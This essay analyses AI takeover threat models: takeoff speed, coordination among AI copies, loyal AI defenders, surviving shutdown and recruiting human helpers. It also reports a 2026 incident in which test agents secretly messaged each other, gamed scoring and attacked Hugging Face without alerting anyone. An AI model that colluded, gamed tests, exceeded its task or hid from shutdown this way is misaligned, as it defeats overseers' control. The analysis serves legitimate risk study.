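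Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The outcome depends on the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. If that average is 0.99, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 7 after 500 rounds, but if it is 1.01, they grow to about 145,000. A small change in the amount of uranium is enough to make this difference, even though the physics is the same.

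Nobody knows which change in the brain mattered most. It may have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold, and that a model three or four times larger might cross it.

The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that greater size alone would take AI quickly from human level to superintelligence. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or slightly more than five successive fourfold increases. The models improved a great deal, but no step gave them an advantage close to the one people have over chimpanzees.

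The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, raised a similar objection about evolution. He argued that brains grew far more before humans appeared than they did between apes and humans, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. For all anyone knows, he suggested, a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that one should expect long periods of little change before a threshold. But then a lack of sudden progress could never count against their theory, which makes it hard to test.

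A different objection is that culture made most of the difference. Bostrom himself argues that slightly better minds mattered because they let people pass on knowledge more effectively. One member of the reading group asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when the important change might have been a specific improvement in storing and communicating information. Another argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Their brains were much like ours, so the difference between them and us must have come from what later generations learned and passed on. Grace makes the same point by comparing Alice and Bob.

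The reply was that people had by then spread over most of the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Culture also requires a brain that can use it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human language and tools, did not learn to talk or build things as children do. The two explanations are compatible. A fairly small change in the brain may have allowed knowledge to accumulate faster than people lost it, with culture then producing most of the growth in human abilities over thousands of generations.

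If that is what happened, the comparison is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Language models learn from human writing, so they have had language and science from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these might not act as thresholds for AI, but suggest that something else might, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning from experience. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so at least one obvious gap remains. An AI that learned permanently from its work, and could share what it learned with every other copy, would accumulate knowledge much faster than any human society. That might produce a sudden change in power, although a system that already knows most of what people have written would have less to gain than the first humans did.

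The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a further objection, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the "changing selection pressures argument". Evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, do science or build a culture, so it is unsurprising that fairly simple changes could have made them much better at these things. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build useful systems, so they should find simple improvements along the way, and progress should be smoother.

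This depends on developers never overlooking anything simple and important for long, but they probably sometimes do. The design behind modern chatbots dates only from 2017, although it took until about 2022 to mature, which gave people some time to notice. Even Christiano still gave a fast transition about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

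### How long AI took to cross the human range

Games are a more direct test of whether AI passes through the human range quickly. If Bostrom is right, programs should take a long time to reach the level of a weak player and very little time to go from there to the level of the best. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has collected the dates when programs reached these levels.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared in about 1957 and played roughly like a human beginner, with a rating of 800. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show that it was the stronger player overall. The highest machine rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. The other figures below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Grace's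 *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and an AI Impacts summary page (2020). The summary page also covers StarCraft (a fast strategy video game) and ImageNet (a test of labelling photographs).

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 years |
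| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Most of these times are the opposite of what Bostrom's picture predicts. The range of human ability in chess and Go is wide. Chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play, then took half a century to surpass the best humans. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level, then more than 30 to reach the top.

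The chess figures do support the claim that progress won't stop at human level. Machine ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average of about 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program had reached 3,558, which is a further 47 points a year. Progress went on at much the same rate, as it should if human level means nothing in particular to a machine. But if programs had improved evenly, they would have needed about 16 years to get from professional level, at 2,200, to the highest human rating ever recorded, 2,882. (These are rough figures, because the early ratings come from poorly documented charts and machines now have their own rating lists.)

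Go shows that progress around the top human level can be much faster than it was in chess. A program first beat a professional on equal terms in October 2015, and AlphaGo defeated the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. In October 2017, its developers revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. That is a lead of about 360 points on the Elo scale used for chess, which chess programs would have needed roughly eight years to gain. Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as evidence for sudden jumps. In a recorded discussion with him and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump.

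Some of the dates are uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which separately studied the same question, found that developers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs overtook an ordinary person. Games may also be a poor guide to the present because companies now spend far more on AI than anyone ever spent on draughts. Nobody has comparable data for the skills that a takeover would require. AI might take several months or several years to get from the level of an ordinary programmer to that of the best hacker in the world.

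The stage could be short even if the human range is wide, because AIs might speed up the research that improves them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Experts in an older survey reported in *The Intelligence Explosion* were less sure. They gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30.

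Yudkowsky and Soares say their main conclusion doesn't depend on speed, because AIs that keep getting better at predicting and influencing the world will eventually surpass people, whether that takes months or decades. They want people to act before AI reaches human level because a short transition would leave less time to prepare.

### From one capable AI to a million copies

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to expect little time between human-level AI and AI that could take over, and it doesn't require individual AIs to improve. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they argue that the hard part is getting computers to do something at all, and that doing it quickly and on a huge scale soon follows. For example, recognising speech and drawing three-dimensional graphics in real time required the most expensive computers for only a few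 years. They therefore expect that once AIs could take over if they had a million copies, they will soon have a million copies.

By one estimate, about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. The true number may have been higher, since Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day would keep 2.2 million copies writing continuously at 100 tokens per second. Even if the lower estimate is right, a company that quadrupled its computing power every year, as OpenAI recently did, would go from 200,000 copies to a million in about 14 months.

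The first human-level AIs might each need more computing than GPT-5. If they needed ten times as much, the same company would have to expand 50-fold, which would take almost three years with new hardware alone. It would take about nine months if the cost of running a given model also fell 50-fold each year, as in the example from *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. So the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would probably be short, but it might not be negligible.

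A bigger weakness is that running copies may not be available for a takeover. A million copies that spend the day answering customers' questions have little chance to pursue a plan of their own, particularly if the company monitors them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the many copies of today's AIs don't all work together, though companies sometimes use groups of copies together to get the best results. Their argument shows how quickly a large population could exist, but its ability to act together depends on how much freedom people give it and whether the copies want the same thing.

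They think a single AI could be dramatically more capable than any human, and that a copy of an AI is unlikely ever to be much like an individual person, so they don't rely on the comparison with a population. This is where they differ most from Karnofsky, who imagines AIs with roughly human skills and expects the danger to come from their numbers.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Bostrom's definitions resolve part of this disagreement. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, present-day corporations come closest to qualifying, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than existing human groups.

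A million copies of a human-level AI, each running at 50 times human speed, would have as much working time as about 200 million full-time employees, nearly a hundred times the staff of the world's largest private employer. If they were even moderately well organised, they would far outperform any existing company in almost every kind of intellectual work. That would make them a collective superintelligence, even though no single copy was cleverer than a person.

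If these copies took over the world, Karnofsky would say that human-level AIs had done it, while someone using Bostrom's terms could say that a superintelligence had. The same confusion affects a five-level scale that OpenAI reportedly used to track progress towards human-level AI. The scale's top level was an AI able to do the work of an organisation, and *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* argues that the higher levels describe superintelligence by Bostrom's definitions.

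The copies could be called superintelligent and still lose. They would vastly outperform any company, but not necessarily humanity as a whole, which has billions of workers as well as armies and factories. Bostrom's superpowers are a better test of whether the copies would win, because he defines them by comparing an AI with the rest of civilisation combined.

People also disagree about whether enough ordinary minds can replace a better one. The history of science suggests that adding researchers can bring poor returns. One member of the reading group, using several lists of important advances, calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, which AIs might be able to fix. Others thought that earlier scientists had already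 made the easy discoveries. A physicist among them said that many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but that publishable ones a few years later were "insanely hard". If they are right, a million AI researchers would face the same difficulty, and a smarter AI might have an advantage that extra copies could not provide.

Bostrom's and Karnofsky's arguments also differ on what would make people safer. If companies stopped improving their models at human level but kept adding copies, they would block the path to takeover that Bostrom describes, at least as long as the copies did not improve themselves. But the danger Karnofsky describes would keep growing as companies built data centres to run more copies.

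## Whether AI copies would act together, and whether other AIs would oppose them

Adding copies makes a takeover easier only if the copies are on the same side. If 100 million human-level AIs all turn against humanity, people have no AI help. If 55 million rebel and the other 45 million keep working for people, the rebels outnumber the loyal AIs by only 10 million, and the armies, police forces and power companies that humans still run could decide the outcome. Each AI that stays loyal instead of rebelling reduces that margin by two, because the rebels lose a member and their opponents gain one.

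Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could take over, according to how much cooperation they would need.

| Situation | What a takeover requires | How hard it is to avoid, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could succeed alone | That AI tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| A group could succeed by cooperating | All the necessary members try, and they can coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
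| Several AIs could succeed by seeking power at about the same time | They make similar choices within a short period, with or without contact | Harder still, because cutting off communication doesn't help |
| Several AIs could succeed by seeking power over a long period | They make similar choices, possibly months or years apart | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to respond |

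A single human-level AI would almost certainly be too weak to take over the world, so the situations that involve several AIs matter most. Some of these situations require no contact between the AIs, and these are easy to overlook. For example, if one group of AIs disrupted a country's communications for its own reasons, others might use the confusion to escape from their developers.

### The case for unity

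Copies of one model start with the same weights, the numbers that training sets, so they have the same knowledge and inclinations, including any goal that training gave them. Human conspirators have to find people who share their aims, and they risk exposure each time they approach someone. A copy could guess how another would respond by considering what it would do in the same position, and the two could exchange long documents in seconds.

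Karnofsky says little about how AIs would coordinate. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He is probably right that finding a way to communicate would be one of the easier steps, but the AIs would still have to agree on a plan and carry it out.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to unite even if their goals differ. *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* quotes his claim that in a world of 20 such systems plus humanity, the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other". Yudkowsky argues that people could not join this cooperation because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. The economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge and so escape the limits that competition places on them.

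Yudkowsky's reason applies poorly to human-level AI, whether or not he is right about superintelligence. Human researchers can't reliably work out a model's intentions by examining its weights. An AI no more capable than they are would have the same difficulty with a rival company's model, even if it could obtain the weights, so it would largely have to trust that model's promises.

### Barnett's doubts

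The researcher Matthew Barnett argues against expecting AIs to unite in an outline he posted online for comment. He notes that wealth among individuals, power among countries and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but one holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. He therefore thinks it unlikely that a single AI, or a united group, could take over a world containing other AIs of comparable power.

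One reader asked why Barnett had left out the distribution of power among species, where humans dominate almost completely. The example is awkward for Barnett, but it doesn't show that AIs would unite. Humans displaced other large animals from much of the planet without a common plan, and while often fighting each other. This is closer to Carlsmith's cases of AIs that seek power separately.

Barnett also denies that the AIs would all be copies of one another. Several companies train their own models, and each company adjusts a model in different ways for different uses. He sees no strong argument that even exact copies would automatically side with each other. He expects AIs that are not copies to get better at coordinating gradually, so people would see power becoming more concentrated and could intervene before it went too far. He thinks that by the time humans handed over control, AIs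 would coordinate only somewhat better than humans do.

This argument has a weak point, which is that it assumes people would act on what they saw. The same reader noted that the harms of climate change have been obvious for decades, yet people have not responded adequately. Also, even if the AIs only gradually got better at coordinating, the effect could be fairly sudden if they waited, like Karnofsky's revolutionaries, until they could act together.

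Barnett is more persuasive about the difficulty of working together. Coordination depends largely on synchronising communication and effort efficiently, which large organisations do badly. A thousand copies form about 500,000 possible pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. In a hierarchy, most pairs don't need to communicate, but a mistake or shutdown at the top affects every copy below.

### Goals for itself and goals for the world

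Whether identical copies of an AI agree depends on what kind of goal they have. If they want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, they all want the same outcome, and none of them cares which copy brings it about. But if each copy wants to own as many paperclips as possible, one copy's gain may be another's loss, even though their weights are identical. Barnett says that AIs might have such "indexical" preferences, which refer to the one who has them.

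Carlsmith uses a similar distinction to decide when a set of copies counts as a single agent. The copies must have a common origin and be working towards the same result in the world, described without reference to themselves. On this view, a selfish person's clones would be separate agents, while an altruist's clones would effectively be one. A practical test is whether a copy would accept being deleted so that the others could succeed, since a copy that cares only about the result has no reason to refuse, unlike one that wants to keep running.

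Nobody can confidently predict whether training would give a model goals for itself or goals for the world. A model rewarded for completing "your task" might learn to care about completing its own tasks, or it might learn to care that such tasks succeed wherever they occur. Even copies with the same goal for the world could disagree about how to achieve it after different experiences, for example if one had spent a month reading a company's documents while another answered customers' questions.

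AIs with different goals would find a joint takeover less attractive, but they might still attempt one. In Carlsmith's comparison, a united group that valued success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with humans at 5 would attempt a takeover if the chance of success were above 5%. If ten factions had to divide the winnings equally, success would be worth only 10 to each, and each would need a chance above 50%. The numbers are invented, and some winnings might not need dividing, but the example illustrates why a coalition of rivals should be more cautious than a group with one aim.

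Barnett thinks that most AIs would do better by trading and getting rich within the law than by going to war, which is wasteful and risky even against a weak opponent. Readers replied that humans would remain a threat as long as they could build new AIs with different goals, and that an AI that expected its advantage to be temporary might rush to use it. Barnett answered that they were again treating the disloyal AIs as one group. He accepted that a shared grievance, such as having no legal rights, could unite them, and suggested granting rights partly for that reason. He still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover over the next 50 years at about 10%.

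### What the Hugging Face agents did

Copies have since had a chance to cooperate without being asked to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face from the agents' side. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited.

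While looking for ways to cheat, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

The agents organised quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. They appointed owners for shared projects and let other agents veto risky steps. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. When there were too many messages to manage, at least two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes. METR thinks the group reached some intermediate results that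 a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and METR noticed no obvious free-riding. But these agents often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left, and several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. Cooperation also served most agents' own interests, since a general way to fool the scoring would help every agent with an impossible task. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and only 21 in helping their peers or the group. (AI tools produced these counts, and METR did not check them in detail.) The agents could have behaved this way whether they shared one goal for the world or each had a similar goal for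 itself.

The group was not completely united. Agents overwrote each other's work, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name. One agent concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that proposed the plan complied. Such refusals were rare, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but "peers doing it. We should continue."

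No agent alerted a human, and only three to six appear to have considered it. This is evidence against the hope that some copies would report the rest, but it is weaker than it seems. If the agents had decided independently, zero reports in about 1,300 transcripts would still be consistent with a reporting rate of roughly one in 400. At that rate, a million copies would produce about 2,500 reports, and the first might be enough to stop a conspiracy. The agents also had no obvious way to contact a human, which their developers could have provided. But their decisions were clearly not independent, and copies that reason alike and read the same messages may all stay silent.

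The agents also shared their mistakes. They spent days trying to defeat a check they expected the scoring system to make, but as METR understands it, OpenAI was not using that check. They could have cheated successfully much earlier. They got the belief from a published paper about the test and spread it to new arrivals through the message board. This kind of mistake is a particular danger for copies, though a thousand human strangers might have made it too.

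The incident is much less informative about power-seeking. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Sixty-six of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in gaining access to shared systems, but the group wanted that access mainly to pass the test. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. It did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which may be part of the explanation.

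The cooperation was also short-lived. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators still active. METR doesn't know why, but the attack had largely subsided before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. To take over, AIs would have to keep cooperating even while people deliberately switched agents off.

### Whether loyal AIs would defend people

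If some AIs tried to take over, people would presumably use other AIs to stop them. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes this as a contest between AIs capable of takeover and equally capable AIs that do what their users intend. If the defenders had the advantage, the world might depend less on difficult international agreements, such as a pause in AI development. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several would end up with most of the power, suggests that several would tend to be safer.

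According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Karnofsky's objection that the defending AIs might join the attackers also applies to defensive technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had argued that better defences could prevent the AIs in the *AI 2027* scenario from killing everyone. The reply was that AIs would design those defences, and that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, which could avoid producing anything that would get in its way.

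This is a good answer within that scenario, where the coalition already exists, but it does not show that one would form. It does show that having many AIs is not enough for safety, because they must also be loyal for reasons that don't all fail together. Suppose people rely on five AI systems, each with a 20% chance of being willing to join a revolt. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is about 0.03%. But if the companies use similar training methods, and there is a 10% chance that those methods produce disloyal AIs everywhere, the chance that all five are willing is at least 10%.

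In another online discussion, one participant suggested that a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. Even with separate histories, these AIs might all turn out to be disloyal and agree to divide what they seized, but they would first have to find out about each other's disloyalty. An AI that proposed a revolt to a loyal one would expose itself, and human-level AIs from different companies would have no certain way to tell which of the others were loyal. This problem would be much smaller for copies of one model.

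The AIs' opponents could also fail to act together. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* criticises Karnofsky's scenario for leaving out geopolitics and the messiness of a world with many actors. This messiness could stop a takeover, because some governments would remain outside the AIs' control, but it could also make a defence fail. Two hostile governments, each with loyal AIs, might refuse to share information about an attack, or one might mistake an AI's first moves for the other's.

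Defenders would also need access to the systems the rebels are using, so loyal AIs could outnumber the rebels and still fail to stop them. An AI that monitors a company's computers can stop another AI there, but an equally capable one that writes advertisements for a different company has no access to those computers.

### How large a lead one developer would need

One developer's AIs might not need allies if they were far enough ahead. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the usual reason for doubting this. On this view, AI progress will be continuous, many organisations will share it by trading and stealing technology, and the leader's rivals will be only slightly behind. If the leader becomes threatening, they will unite against it.

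Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage was still possible even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but is 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of its competitors in technology could plausibly have conquered them. At the faster pace, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to 0.3 to 3 years. Technological leads of that length are fairly common today, so he concluded that one company might have such a lead and keep it.

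One reader questioned the historical comparison, arguing that if the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, its military would soon have broken down because it relied on imports and supply networks that did not yet exist. Advanced technology gives less of an advantage when the rest of the world can't support it. AIs that designed superior weapons could have the same problem if no factory could make the parts.

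Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused two measures of a company's lead. One is the number of ideas it has that its rivals lack, and the other is the time they would need to catch up, which shrinks when everyone discovers things faster.

Suppose an industry produces 100 important ideas a year, and a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas, would give a company a decisive advantage. A company three years ahead has only 300 ideas that its rivals lack. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, because it would amount to 3,000 ideas. But the company's existing 300 ideas would then put it less than four months ahead. To keep a three-year lead, it would need another 2,700 ideas that its rivals lacked.

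How difficult that is depends on where the company's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two companies to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The same is true of the companies if each relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the ideas the leader uses are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

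Kokotajlo still believes that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. This is his judgement, not a result of his model, and 30% would be a large share for any present-day company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 11% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If recent growth rates continued, its share would rise to about 15% by the end of 2026. A company's share of research may differ from its share of computing, and it could move ahead through better ideas, but these estimates are not evidence that one developer's human-level AIs would outnumber everyone else's.

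Theft would reduce the lead further. A rival that stole a trained model could run copies of it as soon as it had enough chips, without repeating the research. Kokotajlo expected secrecy to be easier than during the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades and a whole economy to steal from. A company might have to keep its ideas secret for only a few months or years. But theft could help the AIs as well as the rival government. If both countries ran copies of the same model, and the copies had the same goal for the world, there would be AIs with that goal on both sides.

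Christiano, who is generally sceptical of sudden leads, accepts that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining AIs that already controlled a company and used it to gain control of the government, through advanced lobbying and activism and perhaps some illegal methods, rather than a company at war with the United States. The AIs would then need a lead over the people and AIs trying to protect that government, which could be much smaller than a lead over the world.

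They would still face the other nuclear powers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argued that AI might make a first strike more effective but that near-certain success would remain extremely hard to achieve, partly because nobody can rehearse a strike against the real target. Destroying 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads leaves 30, enough to kill millions of people. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 600, the attacker would need about a 99.998% chance of destroying each one, assuming the chances are independent. Attacking the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be more plausible than attacking the weapons themselves, but the attacker could not test that against the real target either.

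Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong defence against AIs that have taken over one country and threaten the rest, but they are less useful against AIs that have spread through several countries' companies and ministries. Deterrence requires a government to know whom to threaten and to be willing to strike. Few governments would bomb their own cities to destroy a data centre, and the threat might not deter AIs that had no attachment to those cities, as long as enough copies would survive elsewhere with power and working machines.

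## Whether AIs could gain physical power

AIs need electricity and working computers, and for now people supply both. An obvious objection to the idea that software could take over is that people could switch it off. Even if they failed to, power stations need fuel and repairs, cooling systems break down and chips wear out. AIs that killed the people who do this work would soon stop running.

This objection combines three requirements. The AIs would have to survive attempts to shut them down, defeat the police and armies sent against them, and keep their hardware working without human labour. Meeting one does not guarantee the others. A copy running undetected on a rented server would have survived without defeating anyone. AIs that caused a deadly enough pandemic might defeat humanity and then lose electricity within weeks. And AIs that ruled over people who kept going to work could control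 the world without being able to replace human labour.

### Surviving a shutdown

Switching off an AI can be much harder than switching off a data centre, because people have to find every copy, have authority over the computers it runs on, and accept the loss of whatever else those computers do. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the world still has to build the means to shut down an AI on demand, which they call an "Off Switch". It would include ways to monitor AI chips, emergency plans for companies and governments, and international agreements. Without it, a government that discovered a dangerous AI could close the data centres in its own country, but would have to persuade other governments to close theirs.

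Suppose an AI has copied itself to ten places, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each copy. If the chances are independent, at least one copy escapes 65% of the time. With 50 copies, at least one escapes 99.5% of the time. Even if investigators have a 99% chance of finding each of the 50, at least one escapes about 40% of the time. In practice, finding one copy might show investigators how the AI was hiding and lead them to the rest. Any copy that escapes also needs chips before it can run.

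In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky suggests that the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property that human allies owned on paper, where the AIs could safely run servers and factories. He thinks a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. Their electricity use would be harder to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and at GPT-5's rate a thousand AI workers need about 70 chips, which together draw up to 49 kilowatts, roughly what 40 American homes use. A million workers would need up to 49 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 homes use, not counting cooling.

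A group of human-level AIs could plausibly set up the smaller site. This would require no new technology, since human criminals already break into computers, steal money and rent servers.

It is more doubtful that the site could become a military power. Karnofsky imagines a headquarters with enough weapons and human supporters that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The full extent of the threat might also be unclear to them. But a warehouse full of servers lacks a small country's territory, citizens and recognised borders, and police could enter it long before it had an army. The AIs would do better to make a deal with a government, which Karnofsky also mentions, because the government could provide land and soldiers.

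### Recruiting people

All these plans need human help. Karnofsky thinks AIs could get it by manipulation, deception or threats, or by honestly promising to treat their helpers better once they were in charge. How well this would work depends partly on how persuasive AIs are.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours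 of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this narrowed the gap only slightly. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

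The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An AI that argued no better than a good human debater could therefore still be more persuasive in text by writing more.

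In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p, while the AI increased it by 21.3p. But five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

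Recruiting a conspirator is much harder than changing a stranger's opinion or obtaining 21p. A conspirator risks prison and has to keep a secret for months while the effect of the first conversation wears off. The AI could keep talking to its recruits, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations maintain the effect. Their participants had also agreed to take part for pay and had little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests remains largely untested.

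An AI that tries to recruit people also risks being reported by those who refuse. Suppose it chooses its targets so well that one in ten agrees to help and only one in ten reports it. To find ten accomplices, it would have to approach about 100 people, and the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. The authorities might ignore some reports, but openly asking for help would still be very risky.

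A group of human-level AIs would do better to hide its purpose. An electrician wiring a server room for what appears to be a trading firm would have no reason to report it. Getting help this way takes money and a believable story more than exceptional persuasiveness. Winning over a general or a minister would depend more on persuasion, and no experiment has come close to testing whether AIs could do it.

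### Defeating human forces

An AI could also have human allies fight for it. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger one this way. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, and by the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, even though some of his enemies had more cannon.

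Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain this. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He suspects that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice at conquest. The Portuguese, for example, had been taking ports along the African coast for over a century. He concludes that an AI might take over with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. It could advise one group of humans in a conflict with others and gradually become that group's real ruler.

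Matthew Barnett replied that the main cause was disease, citing the historian Alfred Crosby among others. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Until the late 19th century, Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

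Smallpox weakened the Aztec defenders before the final siege, but disease can't explain everything, because Cortés had taken their emperor hostage before the epidemic swept through Mexico. Afonso succeeded without a plague, though he wanted only ports, not the empires behind them. The evidence for superior cunning is also questionable. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate history essay, that Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and belittle the local population. Writers with those aims had reason to credit the victory to Spanish skill.

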